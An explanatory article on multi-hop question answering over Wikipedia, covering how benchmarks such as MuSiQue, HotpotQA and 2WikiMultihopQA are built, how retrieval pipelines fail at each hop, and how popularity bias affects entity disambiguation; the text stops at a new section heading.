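# Multi-hop question answering over Wikipedia as a test of pipeline reliability

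## Multi-hop questions and the pipeline that answers them

Question answering is the field of computing that builds programs to answer questions in ordinary language. Some questions need a single fact, such as the capital of a country. A multi-hop question needs two or more, and the program must use one fact to find the next or combine several facts. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The program must identify the first president, Sam Nujoma, before it can search for his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba.

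The benchmark from that work, a set of test questions with known answers, is also called MuSiQue. It has about 25,000 questions of two to four steps, all drawn from Wikipedia text. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, had already collected some 113,000 questions from Wikipedia, mostly by paying crowd workers to write them. Researchers use these collections to test language models together with the search software around them. Both include each question's answer and supporting text, and MuSiQue adds the intended steps. When a system gets a question wrong, a researcher can check those steps to look for where it failed.

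### One question, start to finish

One question in MuSiQue is "Who is the spouse of the Green performer?" *Green* is a 1978 album by the British guitarist Steve Hillage, and the answer is his partner, the French keyboard player Miquette Giraudy. *ATTUNER* (2026), a paper on speeding up language models, prints the question with its answer and two supporting passages.

The vocabulary of the field fits this example well. An entity is one particular person, place, work or thing, as distinct from the name it may share with others. The album is an entity, while "Green" is only a name. An attribute is a property of an entity together with its value, such as the album's performer, Steve Hillage. A hop is one step from an entity to one of its attributes, so this question has two: from the album to its performer, and from the performer to his spouse. Hillage is the bridge entity, which means that he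 is the answer to one hop and the subject of the next. The question does not mention him, and usually a multi-hop question leaves its bridge entity out. (Yang and colleagues illustrate the term with the birthday of "the singer and songwriter of Radiohead", where the bridge is Thom Yorke.)

A pipeline is the series of operations between the question and the answer. For this question a faultless run looks like this:

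| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Split the question | "Who is the spouse of the Green performer?" | Two sub-questions: the performer of Green, then the spouse of that person |
| Resolve the name | "Green", a thing that has a performer | The album by Steve Hillage |
| Fetch a passage, hop 1 | The album, and the property "performer" | The opening of the article "Green (Steve Hillage album)" |
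| Read the attribute, hop 1 | That passage | Steve Hillage |
| Pass on the bridge entity | "Steve Hillage" and the unfinished second sub-question | "Who is the spouse of Steve Hillage?" |
| Fetch a passage, hop 2 | The completed sub-question | The opening of the article "Miquette Giraudy" |
| Read the attribute, hop 2 | That passage | Miquette Giraudy |
| Give the answer | The result of the last hop | "Miquette Giraudy" |

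MuSiQue stores each question already split into sub-questions, often in a clipped notation. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, give the example "Green ≫ performer", which they had a language model rewrite as "Who is the performer of Green?" A later sub-question can contain a placeholder such as #1, which, as *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, stands for the answer to an earlier one. A system under test normally has to split the question itself, and the sub-questions may not form a simple chain. To find when the first establishment that McDonaldization is named after opened in the country where Horndean is located, a system needs two independent lookups, one to find McDonald's and one to find England. It then combines the two answers in a last step to get 1974.

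Entity disambiguation means deciding which of several entities a name refers to. Other albums are also called *Green*, and a system that chooses one of them can carry out every later stage correctly and still name the wrong performer's spouse. Choosing the right album also makes the first hop very easy, because Wikipedia includes Hillage's name in the article's title to distinguish the album from the others.

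**Fetching.** The gold passage for a hop is the passage that the benchmark marks as holding the needed fact. According to *ConRAG* (2026), each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs, of which one per hop is gold and the rest are distractors, some of them hard to tell from the gold ones. The gold passage for the second hop of the Green question comes from Giraudy's article, so its title is the answer. A system cannot look it up by title without already knowing the answer, and has to find it through Hillage's name in the text. Hillage's own article also calls Giraudy his longtime partner, so a system could get the fact there without fetching the gold passage. Mo and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the fetched text was enough to answer each sub-question. Among the 3,129 hops where their system had missed the gold passage, the model judged the text sufficient in 468, or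 15%.

**Reading.** Giraudy's passage describes her as "best known for her work in Gong and with her partner Steve Hillage". The word "spouse" does not occur in it. A system has to treat "partner" as good enough, and a pedantic one could reasonably reply that the passage leaves the marriage open. Three different things can go wrong around this point, and they need separate names. In a retrieval failure, the system never fetched the passage with the needed fact. An absent fact means that the system fetched the gold passage but the passage does not state the fact. An extraction error is a mistake in reading: the fact is there in the fetched text and the system returns something else. (Mo and colleagues use "extraction failure" for an absent fact, which invites confusion.)

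After the first hop, the pipeline puts the name of the bridge entity into the second sub-question, which no longer mentions the album. A wrong name fits there as well as the right one, so nothing in "Who is the spouse of X?" indicates to later stages that X is wrong.

**Giving the answer.** The reference answer is the one the benchmark counts as correct, here "Miquette Giraudy". Researchers working on MuSiQue compare a system's answer with it in at least three ways. *Compositional Self-Improvement* uses exact match, which accepts only the same words as the reference or one of its listed aliases. *ATTUNER* reports token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Mo and colleagues use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the two answers agree. An answer of "Giraudy" would get partial credit under token F1 and probably full marks from a judge, but exact match would accept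 it only if it were a listed alias.

### Why Wikipedia and Wikidata

Wikipedia is convenient for this kind of test because its articles are about entities and its editors link them to one another. A link from a word to another article identifies which entity the word means. Yang and colleagues collected the links in the first paragraph of every English Wikipedia article, treated each link as a sign that the two entities are related, and asked crowd workers to write questions about pairs of linked paragraphs.

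Wikidata, a companion database that volunteers have edited since 2012, stores similar knowledge as triples, each made up of a subject, a property and a value. The first hop of the Green question is the triple (Green, performer, Steve Hillage). Every entity has a unique identifier, the letter Q followed by a number, so two albums called *Green* have different identifiers. MuSiQue's terse sub-questions come from triples like this with the value left blank. That probably explains why the question uses "spouse", which comes from Wikidata's fixed set of properties, while the passage, written as biography, uses "partner".

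Wikipedia has two more practical advantages. Anyone who doubts a reference answer can check the page. Anyone can also download a complete copy of Wikipedia, so a benchmark can use a fixed copy, and two laboratories that run the test years apart will search the same text. This matters because claims about spouses, employers and football teams can go out of date. So can the MuSiQue passage that says Giraudy and Hillage "currently" form the core of System 7.

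One drawback of using Wikipedia is that language models are usually trained on it, so a model may be able to answer a question without retrieving anything. Researchers call this stored knowledge parametric memory, and they measure it with a closed-book test, which gives the model the question with no retrieved text or tools.

### Two designs

The older design is a fixed pipeline that retrieves passages and then reads them. In the simplest version, the system searches once, using the question as the query, and a model extracts an answer from the results. This works poorly for chained questions, as the Green question shows. The stored passage about Giraudy contains neither "Green" nor "spouse", and its closest word to "performer" is "performances", so a keyword search is very unlikely to return it. More elaborate versions repeat a fixed sequence of stages for each hop. *State-Centric Decision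 Process* (2026) describes one for MuSiQue. A language model writes the sub-questions, a keyword search finds passages, the system extracts an answer and inserts it in the next sub-question, and another model call checks each hop before the system continues. The system also rejects certain final answers, including bridge entities, answers longer than 15 words and, for "when" questions, answers without a number. It has information that an ordinary user would not provide, because it reads the number of hops from the task's identifier, which begins with "2hop" for the Green question.

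The newer design is an agent, a language model that searches in a loop and chooses each step based on what it has found. Two methods from 2023 established this design. In Self-Ask, by Press and colleagues, the model writes explicit sub-questions and looks up an answer to each. In ReAct, by Yao and colleagues, it alternates between written reasoning and actions such as a search. The pipeline that Mo and colleagues tested follows Self-Ask. At each turn the model (GPT-4.1-mini, from 2025) either writes a sub-question, which retrieves three passages, or gives a final answer. The passages accumulate from turn to turn. For the Green question the model would ideally stop after two searches, but nothing forces it to. Harder questions can take far more rounds. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) prints the record of an agent that took 36 rounds to correctly identify a band from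 a few scattered clues.

Searching repeatedly seems to help. In *ActiShade* (2026), which tested small open models, a single search with the original question gave a token F1 of 16.1 on MuSiQue, and a version that searched over several rounds reached 22.8. The second system also kept other parts of the ActiShade method, so the repeated searching may not account for the whole gain. An agent's freedom also makes its record harder to inspect. A fixed pipeline leaves one output per stage, but an agent may merge two hops into one search, take them in a different order or go back and repair an early mistake, so a researcher has to work out which part of the log belongs to which hop.

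### What reliability means here

Pipeline reliability on multi-hop questions is how often every stage works correctly on every hop. Final-answer accuracy is much easier to measure, and people tend to quote it as if it were the same thing. The chances of success at each stage multiply, so a long chain of fairly good stages can still fail most of the time. But a system can give the correct answer even when a stage fails, because it remembered the answer from training or found a shortcut that skips a hop.

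Mo and colleagues' results show that this second case is not rare. Their Self-Ask pipeline answered 51.9% of 2,417 MuSiQue questions correctly. All of these questions have a second hop, but the judge rated the text retrieved by that point as sufficient to answer the second sub-question in only 43.7% of them. So, by the judge's ratings, the pipeline answered at least 8% of the questions correctly without having the fact for the second hop when it needed it. Some of these ratings may be wrong. The judge's ratings differed from those of human annotators on 16 of 200 sampled hops, and were stricter on 12 of the 16. The agent may also have found the missing fact in a later search. But 8% is a minimum, since it assumes that every question with sufficient text at the second hop also had sufficient text at all its other hops and was answered correctly.

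## How benchmarks are built from linked pages and facts

Mo and colleagues could find those questions only because MuSiQue records a sub-question and a gold passage for every hop. Many benchmarks record less, and what they record depends largely on how their builders made the questions. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue are still regularly used together, as in *STEPER* (2025), a method for training language models to reason over several rounds of retrieval. HotpotQA's builders started from linked pages, 2WikiMultihopQA's from linked facts and MuSiQue's from existing questions.

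### HotpotQA: a worker and two linked pages

Yang and colleagues collected first-paragraph links from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 October 2017. These links form a graph, with an arrow from each article to every article its first paragraph links to. The subject of a linked article usually makes a good bridge entity, as Thom Yorke does in the Radiohead example.

Some links are less suitable for writing questions. All kinds of pages link to articles on countries but have little in common with them, and few crowd workers can think of an interesting question about the internet protocol IPv4. Yang and colleagues therefore tried out sample pairs of linked pages from 591 categories of popular pages and kept the categories in which a two-step question was usually possible.

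Software then chose what each worker would see. Three times out of four it drew a linked pair from the graph. Otherwise it drew two entries from one of 42 curated lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains, and the worker wrote a question comparing them. Some of these had to be yes/no questions, so that answering them would require both articles. The Iron Maiden article alone is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both.

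The worker wrote the question and its answer, and marked the sentences that supported the answer. One question is about the former band of a Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the release of the album *Apple*. The answer is Malfunkshun. The worker marked five sentences, two from the article on a Malfunkshun album and three from the article on Mother Love Bone.

HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions, but that total slightly overstates the number of hard multi-hop questions. About 18,000 came from prolific workers whose questions were mostly single-hop, needing only one of the two paragraphs. The project's own 2018 model could already answer about 57,000 others with confidence. Both groups went into the training data. The development set and the two test sets, with 7,405 questions each, come from the harder remainder.

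Even in HotpotQA, many questions are not chains. When Yang and colleagues sorted 100 development and test questions by hand, 42 required the reader to identify a bridge entity and then look something up about it, and 6 more used a bridge entity in a looser way. Another 27 were comparisons, and 15 asked for the one entity that satisfies several conditions. Of the rest, 2 needed more than two facts, 6 needed only one paragraph, and 2 had no answer in the text. A pipeline can pass on the wrong bridge entity only when a question has one, so a single HotpotQA score combines questions in which different stages can fail.

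### 2WikiMultihopQA: templates over Wikidata

Ho and colleagues released 2WikiMultihopQA in 2020. They generated its questions from Wikidata triples instead of asking workers to write them. Two triples form a chain when the value of one is the subject of the other, as in (Elizabeth II, father, George VI) and (George VI, father, George V). A template with slots for the subject and the two properties can turn this pair into "Who is the father of Elizabeth II's father?"

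A logical rule can replace a chain of facts with a single relation. The father of someone's father is that person's paternal grandfather, so a question can ask "Who is the paternal grandfather of Elizabeth II?" This seems to ask for a single fact, but a system may still have to find George VI first. *ConRAG* counts 28 such rules and calls the resulting questions inference questions. Questions that spell out the chain are compositional questions. There are also comparison questions, and bridge comparisons, which combine a comparison with a chain. For example, to decide which of two films has the older director, a system needs both directors and then both dates of birth, four facts in all.

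Each question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, which are the gold paragraphs plus distractors picked by a keyword-based search. It also includes its evidence, the chain of triples from which the software generated it. Because one entity can have several names, the maintainers added Wikidata identifiers to the evidence and answers in December 2020 for all inference and compositional questions, and for comparison questions that depend on a country. With these identifiers, a scoring program can accept another name for the right person. It can also reject a different person with the same name, which is impossible by comparing words alone.

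Templates make it easy to generate many questions, and 2WikiMultihopQA has 192,606, but the questions are much alike. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the benchmark's limited set of hand-written rules makes it easy for large language models, and their measurements support this. Given 20,000 training questions, their best model scored 79.8 in token F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, where human workers scored 83.2. On MuSiQue, the best model scored 49.8 and the workers 78.0. These models date from 2021, and the gap between models and workers has certainly narrowed since, but the same models did far better on the questions made from templates.

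A second weakness is harder to see in a score. The questions come from Wikidata and the passages from Wikipedia, and different volunteers maintain the two. Wikidata can list an attribute that the Wikipedia paragraph does not mention, so a system could have the gold passage and still lack the fact it needs.

### MuSiQue: single-hop questions joined together

Trivedi and colleagues built multi-hop questions by combining existing single-hop ones. They pooled five collections of single-hop questions on English Wikipedia, each question with its paragraph and answer, and looked for pairs in which the answer to one question appears in the other question. For example, the answer to "Who was the first president of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so it can be combined with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to make "Who succeeded the first president of Namibia?"

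Mistakes compound when questions are joined, so the team first tried to remove bad questions. They dropped any question that none of five trained models could answer even partly correctly, assuming its reference answer was probably wrong. This must also have removed some questions that were just hard. They also required that the two questions use different paragraphs and that the final answer not appear in the first question.

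#### Are the two mentions the same entity?

The same name can refer to different things in two questions. An answer of "Green" from one collection and a mention of "Green" in another could be two different albums. Trivedi and colleagues used three automatic tests to check that two mentions matched. A tagging program had to assign both mentions the same type, such as person or place. A Wikipedia search for each mention had to return the same first result. An entity linker, a model that chooses the Wikipedia article a mention refers to, had to choose the same article for both.

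If both mentions have the same spelling, the two searches are identical and return the same first result, even when the questions mean different entities. The type test can't separate two entities of the same type, such as two albums. When entities share both a name and a type, nearly all the protection comes from the linker and from the crowd workers who later wrote the final questions. The workers saw the paragraphs side by side and first had to confirm that each joined pair of mentions referred to one entity. They rejected 8% of the pairs. Trivedi and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that the automatic tests worked well, but the rejected pairs had passed three tests, and the number of wrong pairs the workers missed is unknown.

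#### Is each hop needed?

A question written to require two hops may need only one. Trivedi and colleagues give a HotpotQA example about the famous satirical novel by the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A system is meant to identify Kurt Vonnegut first, but the supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so it can skip that step.

Suppose that a model answers each step correctly with probability *p* when it has the previous answers, and with a lower probability *r* when it does not. A model that works through all *k* steps succeeds with probability at most $p^k$, while one that skips to the last step succeeds with probability up to *r*. With *p* = 0.8 and four hops, working through every step succeeds at most about 41% of the time, so a model that can guess the last step half the time does better by skipping the rest. A good benchmark therefore needs *r*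 to be smaller than $p^k$.

The test for this, which they call the MuSiQue condition, has two parts:

$$M(q_i^{m_j}; C) \neq a_i \ \text{for every link } q_j \to q_i, \qquad M(q_i; \varnothing) \neq a_i \ \text{for every step } q_i$$

*M* is a strong trained model, *C* is the set of supplied paragraphs, $a_i$ is the correct answer to sub-question $q_i$, and $q_i^{m_j}$ is $q_i$ with the answer to the earlier step $q_j$ blanked out. The left-hand part requires the model to fail when the bridge entity is hidden, and the right-hand part requires it to fail when it has no paragraphs, which excludes sub-questions it can answer from memory.

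In practice the team enforced an approximation. For questions that open a chain, they trained models to answer without a paragraph and kept a question only if the average token F1 was below 0.5. For later questions, they blanked out the bridge entity, supplied the gold paragraph with nine distractors, and kept a question if the models' answers scored 0.25 or less, or up to 0.75 if the models had not perfectly identified the gold paragraph. They chose these cut-offs after reading sample predictions.

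The filter kept only 26.5% of the later questions, compared with 74.5% of the opening ones. When the team repeated the procedure on the finished validation set, with models trained on the finished data, 79.0% of the later questions and 87.7% of the opening ones passed. So the filter removed most of the questions that had a shortcut, but by the same test about a fifth of the later questions in the finished set still had one.

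The first half of the test is the most outdated part. It shows that a 2021 model could not answer without the paragraph, but a far larger model trained on Wikipedia may well know the answer.

#### From pairs to finished questions

The team used the surviving pairs as links to build questions in six shapes, with two to four hops each. Some shapes are straight chains. One four-hop question asks when Napoleon occupied a certain city. To answer it, a system has to identify the woman who brought the Louis XVI style to court (Marie Antoinette), her mother (Maria Theresa), the city where Maria Theresa died (Vienna), and the year Napoleon occupied it (1805). Other shapes have independent branches that meet in a later step, like the McDonaldization question. The team let each bridge entity appear in at most 25 questions so that a few popular entities would not dominate.

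Seventeen workers, chosen from 100 candidates, then turned each set of sub-questions into one question in ordinary English. The finished dataset has 24,814 questions, of which 68% have two hops, 24% three and 8% four. Longer chains are more common in the 2,417 development questions that Mo and colleagues and many others use for testing. Of these, 1,252 have two hops, 760 three and 405 four.

To find distractors, the builders searched with the sub-questions after deleting the intermediate answers from them. They searched only among paragraphs that are gold passages for other questions in the pool. The distractors therefore resemble gold passages in length and style, and often in topic.

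Each question also has an unanswerable version. To make it, the builders chose one of the question's sub-questions at random and rebuilt the set of 20 paragraphs so that none contained the answer to that sub-question. A system should report that it cannot answer. If it gives the reference answer anyway, it took that answer from memory or a shortcut. One of the researchers checked 50 cases by hand and found that 45 of the labels were right. The unanswerable versions would be a useful test of reliability, but papers often use only the answerable ones, as *Compositional Self-Improvement* does.

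### What each benchmark records

| Benchmark | How a question begins | What the record contains | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | A worker reads two paragraphs, linked or from one list | Two gold paragraphs and the supporting sentences | Whether the system fetched both paragraphs and relied on the right sentences |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Software fills a template from Wikidata triples | Gold paragraphs, supporting sentences, the chain of triples and many Wikidata identifiers | The subject, property and value at each step |
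| MuSiQue | Researchers join existing single-hop questions | One gold paragraph per hop, the sub-questions and the intermediate answers | The passage fetched and the answer found at each hop |

All three benchmarks mark the gold passages, so a researcher can detect a retrieval failure in any of them. They differ in which later errors a researcher can detect. In the Mother Love Bone question, the bridge entity is the singer Andrew Wood. A person can find his name in the marked sentences, but HotpotQA has no field that identifies him as the answer to a first hop, so a program cannot detect when a system settles on another member of the band. Trivedi and colleagues could not train one of their models on HotpotQA because the model answers one sub-question at a time, and the benchmark has neither the sub-questions nor the intermediate answers.

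MuSiQue has the opposite gap. It marks supporting passages but not the sentences within them, as *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) points out. A researcher can see that a system fetched the right paragraph and then returned the wrong intermediate answer, but cannot tell from the record whether the system misread the paragraph or the paragraph never stated the fact. Telling these cases apart takes a human reader or a model acting as judge, the approach Mo and colleagues used.

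Only the triples of 2WikiMultihopQA separate the choice of entity from the choice of attribute. When a question requires finding a person's father, a system that looks up the person's mother has the wrong property, while one that looks up the father of someone else with the same name has the wrong subject. Either error would appear in a MuSiQue record only as an intermediate answer that does not match.

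Each of these records describes the route the builders intended. If a system reaches the same fact through a different article, such as Steve Hillage's page in the Miquette Giraudy example, it appears to have missed a passage even though it made no mistake.

### Given paragraphs or all of Wikipedia

HotpotQA questions can test either reading or search, and the benchmark has an official setting for each. In the distractor setting, a system receives two gold paragraphs and eight others retrieved by searching with the question's words. In the full-wiki setting, it receives only the question and must search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, which number more than five million.

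Yang and colleagues' reader had a token F1 of 59.0 on the HotpotQA test questions when given ten paragraphs, but the same reader had only 34.4 when the system had to search all of Wikipedia. On the development set, F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4 for questions built around a bridge entity, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 for comparison questions. A comparison question usually names both of its entities, so one search on its words finds both articles. A bridge question names only one, and the 2018 system did not run a second search to find the other. HotpotQA scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the setting is reported.

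MuSiQue was designed for answering questions from given paragraphs and has no official full-Wikipedia version. Researchers who want to test retrieval on it have to build their own collection to search, often by pooling those paragraphs. *STEPER* merged the paragraphs supplied with each dataset's questions into one searchable collection per dataset, following the set-up of an earlier retrieval method called IRCoT. The pool is much larger than the 20 paragraphs supplied with each MuSiQue question and much smaller than Wikipedia. It is also unusually easy to search, because every gold passage is certain to be in it.

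Pooling can make questions ambiguous, a problem the builders did not plan for. A short name with only one plausible reading within a question's own 20 paragraphs may have several in the pool, and more in all of Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues required their workers to write out complete entity names, and they judge that most HotpotQA questions remain unambiguous when a system searches all of Wikipedia. MuSiQue's construction does not guarantee this, as "the Green performer" shows. Some apparent failures of entity disambiguation on MuSiQue probably occur because researchers use questions outside the setting they were written for.

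### Newer sets

Builders of later benchmarks have mostly tried to make the questions harder, more natural or both. Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, introduced FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each take 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles to answer. They first tried to have a language model write the questions, but more than 30% of the results contained invented questions or answers, so they gave the same instructions to human annotators. Many FRAMES questions add a calculation or conversion to the lookup, such as finding the year a country was founded, adding five and writing the result in Roman numerals. They also removed yes/no questions, since a guess would be right half the time.

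FRAMES lists the articles needed for each question but does not break the question into sub-questions. The list is enough to separate retrieval failures from failures in later steps. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, answered 40.8% of the questions correctly from memory and 72.9% when given all the listed articles. Better retrieval could not have fixed the remaining 27%, and about four fifths of those failures involved arithmetic, tables or the final conversion.

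Questions in *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) draw on many more pages. Workers were asked to imagine a particular person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef, and write questions that person might ask. The 1,315 questions need a median of 12 Wikipedia pages each, and a few very large ones raise the average to 43.3. One question, about whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader, needs 719 pages.

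No single worker could answer that, so specialist workers split each question into steps, other workers answered the small questions one at a time, and a program did the counting and sorting. MoNaCo holds some 90,000 intermediate questions with their answers, and for each the page, the section and the sentence or table column that supports it. This is the most detailed record of any benchmark described here, but it does not fit every system. *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wedge, Stutter and colleagues, 2026) uses MoNaCo to test a search system that works with chunks, the short pieces into which an index cuts each document. MoNaCo does not specify which chunks are gold, so the paper scores only the final answers, not retrieval.

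BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests agents that search the open web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as 1,266 human-written questions that are difficult to solve but have short, easily verified answers. The writers confirmed that the models of the time could not solve them. Wolfson and colleagues object that the questions are closer to trivia than to real requests, because the writer already knows the answer and is trying to make it hard to find. A bigger problem for measuring a pipeline is that BrowseComp provides the question and the answer but no chain, so a wrong answer does not show which stage failed.

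*LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to combine a search on that scale with a recorded chain. An agent has to find its evidence among about 40 million files from Wikipedia and the US government's open-data site. A task needs about 13 files on average, only two of them from Wikipedia. Human annotators wrote the 1,007 tasks as sequences of sub-questions in which each answer is needed for the next, then rewrote each sequence as one question that does not name the files.

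### Frozen copies and live pages

A frozen snapshot is a copy of the text from one date that every system searches. HotpotQA and *LAKEQA* use one, as does any test that supplies the paragraphs. Gold passages therefore stay at their recorded locations. On live pages, editors change the wording, update facts and move them to other articles. An agent on BrowseComp searches the web as it is on the day of the test.

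Yang and colleagues illustrate bridge questions with "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" The player is Buddy Hield, and his paragraph in the 2017 Wikipedia snapshot lists his team as the Sacramento Kings. Hield left the Kings in 2022, so an agent that correctly reports his team from his current page is marked wrong. A MuSiQue question has the same weakness. Its last step asks for the current prime minister of Jamaica, and its reference answer is Andrew Holness, even if someone else holds the office when the test is run.

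Krishna and colleagues measured how quickly answers go out of date. Three months after collecting their questions, they had annotators check the answers again and dropped the 5.5% that were no longer true. At a constant rate, a benchmark would lose about a fifth of its questions in a year, although the loss would probably slow down because the answers most likely to change go first. Wolfson and colleagues labelled every MoNaCo answer by how long it should last. About half should never change, 34% should change every few years and 16% every year. They also published the date of each answer, so later users can set aside questions that have expired.

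Even when a benchmark freezes its text, a language model trained in 2025 has probably learned about Hield's later teams, which contradict the snapshot. A system that answers from the supplied paragraph is marked correct, while one that answers from its more recent knowledge is marked wrong, although its answer is closer to the truth. Krishna and colleagues deal with this by writing the date into the question, as in "As of August 1, 2024". The date keeps the reference answer correct, but an agent that searches live pages still has to work out what was true on that date from an article that editors have since rewritten.

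## Finding the right entity

Even with a frozen copy of Wikipedia, a system has to work out which page a name refers to. In "Who is the spouse of the Green performer?", "Green" refers to Steve Hillage's album, but R.E.M.'s 1988 album of the same name is much better known.

### From a name to a page

Entity linkers, like the one MuSiQue's builders used to compare mentions, make this choice explicitly. *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation* (Pons, Bilalli and Queralt, 2025) divides the task into three steps. A program first finds the words that might name something. It then generates candidates, usually by counting which articles Wikipedia's editors link to from those words, and keeps the top few. Finally, it disambiguates by picking one candidate.

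The lists are short; Pons and colleagues used ten candidates per name. "Green" can mean a colour, a political movement, a surname or one of many songs and albums, so a list of ten could easily omit Hillage's album, and the last step can only pick from the list.

If both albums make the list, two kinds of evidence compete. A simple model of the choice multiplies them:

$$P(e \mid \text{name}, \text{context}) \propto P(e \mid \text{name}) \times P(\text{context} \mid e)$$

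Here *e* is a candidate entity. The first factor is popularity, meaning how often people use the name for *e*. The second is how well the surrounding words fit *e*. Suppose that of all the links from the word "Green" to one of these two albums, 95 in 100 lead to R.E.M.'s. Popularity then favours R.E.M.'s album by 19 to 1, so the rest of the question has to favour Hillage's by more than that to outweigh it. The word "performer" doesn't help, since both albums have one, but "spouse" strongly favours Hillage's because a band cannot have a spouse.

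Pons and colleagues use this kind of clue in a program that has a language model choose a class of entity before it compares individuals. "Justin" near "MTV awards" is more likely to refer to a musician than a politician, so choosing the class first rules out Justin Trudeau. For the Green question, the program would have to look one hop ahead, because the useful class is the performer's, not the album's.

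Splitting the question separates the clue from the name, because the first sub-question is "Who is the performer of Green?" and "spouse" appears only in the second. A system that chose the wrong album then looks for the spouse of R.E.M. An agent might notice that a band has no spouse and go back, but a fixed pipeline would probably search anyway and return the wife of one of the band's members.

Most question-answering systems have no linking step. They send the sub-question to a retriever, the component that searches the text collection, and read the highest-ranked passages, so the ranking determines which entity the name is taken to mean. Mo and colleagues' pipeline reads three passages per search. If all three are about R.E.M.'s album, the model receives nothing about Hillage's, and the log shows no step where the system chose between them.

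### AmbER sets: questions about the less famous namesake

Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, test for this hidden choice with AmbER sets, which are groups of entities that share a name, together with questions about them. One set covers two people called Abe Lincoln, the president and a jazz musician. A retriever that returns the president's page for a question about the president may be using the whole question, or it may return that page for any question containing the name. A question about the musician distinguishes the two cases. For "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?", one of the systems they tested ranked the president first, his assassin John Wilkes Booth second, and the musician, who played the trombone, sixth.

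Chen and colleagues used software to build the sets from Wikidata. They collected every alias, meaning any name under which Wikidata lists an entity, and kept those that several entities share. They used Wikipedia page views from October 2019 to decide which entity in each set was the popular one, and dropped sets in which its lead was under 10%. For each entity they gathered properties from a fixed list, such as instrument, sports team or record label, and discarded any property that two entities in a set both had. This ruled out "Where was Abe Lincoln born?", which fits every Abe Lincoln, and "Who is the performer of Green?" if the set held two albums called Green. The answer also had to appear near the start of the entity's Wikipedia article. They then used templates to turn the remaining facts into 5,942 questions about people and 13,804 about other things, including films, songs and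 companies.

Chen and colleagues tested four retrievers. TF-IDF matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. DPR compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. BLINK and Bootleg are entity linkers that rank the pages of the entities they detect. Chen and colleagues checked whether each retriever ranked the gold page first. They also measured entity confusion, the percentage of questions for which a retriever ranks a page about another entity in the same set above the gold page. The table gives their results for questions about people, in percent.

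| Retriever | Right page first, popular entity | Right page first, less popular entities | Sets with every question right | Entity confusion, popular entity | Entity confusion, less popular entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 27.9 | 76.1 |
| DPR | 19.6 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 27.0 |
| BLINK | 40.5 | 24.6 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 27.6 |
| Bootleg | 77.1 | 59.1 | 36.1 | 3.7 | 28.7 |

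Every retriever did worse on the less popular entities, and the gap tended to grow with the difference in page views. TF-IDF does not use popularity directly, yet its accuracy fell by a factor of almost four. Chen and colleagues suspect that popular entities have longer articles, which repeat the name more often.

A retriever that always returned the most famous entity with a given name would get no set entirely right. Bootleg got 36.1% of the sets about people entirely right, and 29.0% of the others.

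DPR and Bootleg have nearly the same rate of entity confusion (ranking a namesake above the right page) on less popular people, but namesakes are involved in a much smaller share of DPR's misses. DPR put the right page first for only 7.9% of these questions and ranked a namesake above it for 27.0%. In the other 65% or so, the pages ranked above the right one were not about namesakes. Bootleg missed 40.9% of the questions, and a namesake ranked above the right page in about 70% of those misses. The same was true of about 82% of TF-IDF's misses.

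Seven people answered about 120 AmbER questions, each time choosing among three pages about entities in the same set. They chose correctly on every question about people and on 97.9% of the others, while the best retriever on the same task reached 79.6% and 74.1%. But comparing three pages is easier than working from the question alone. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, relabelled 400 AmbER queries and judged 317 of them ambiguous, meaning that the valid answers contradict one another unless the reader settles on one interpretation. Wikidata is incomplete, so a property that it records for one namesake may well apply to another. If those 400 are typical, some of the retrievers' errors were reasonable readings of the question.

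#### Newer retrievers

Much larger embedding models still show popularity bias. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several on PopQA, a set of questions about entities ranging from obscure to famous, and checked whether any of the top ten passages contained the answer. For NV-Embed, one of the strongest, at least one did for 89.9% of questions about the most common entities and 55.0% of those about the rarest. BM25, a decades-old keyword method related to TF-IDF, did better on the rarest, at 62.6%. Entities in PopQA need not share a name with another entity, so this weakness is more general than the one AmbER sets measure. Both weaknesses make it harder to find Hillage's album.

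Training can reduce this weakness. Zhang and colleagues generated questions about rare entities from Wikidata and kept the ones whose wording a second model could reconstruct from the embedding, reasoning that a retriever learns these most easily. A small retriever trained on them reached 74.5% on the rarest entities. It improved most on names that are simple to write but easy to confuse, such as Pope John X and Pope John XIX. On the most common entities it scored 81.3%, well below NV-Embed. On a second benchmark, it beat the best rival on rare entities by only about five points.

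### Reading pages about several namesakes

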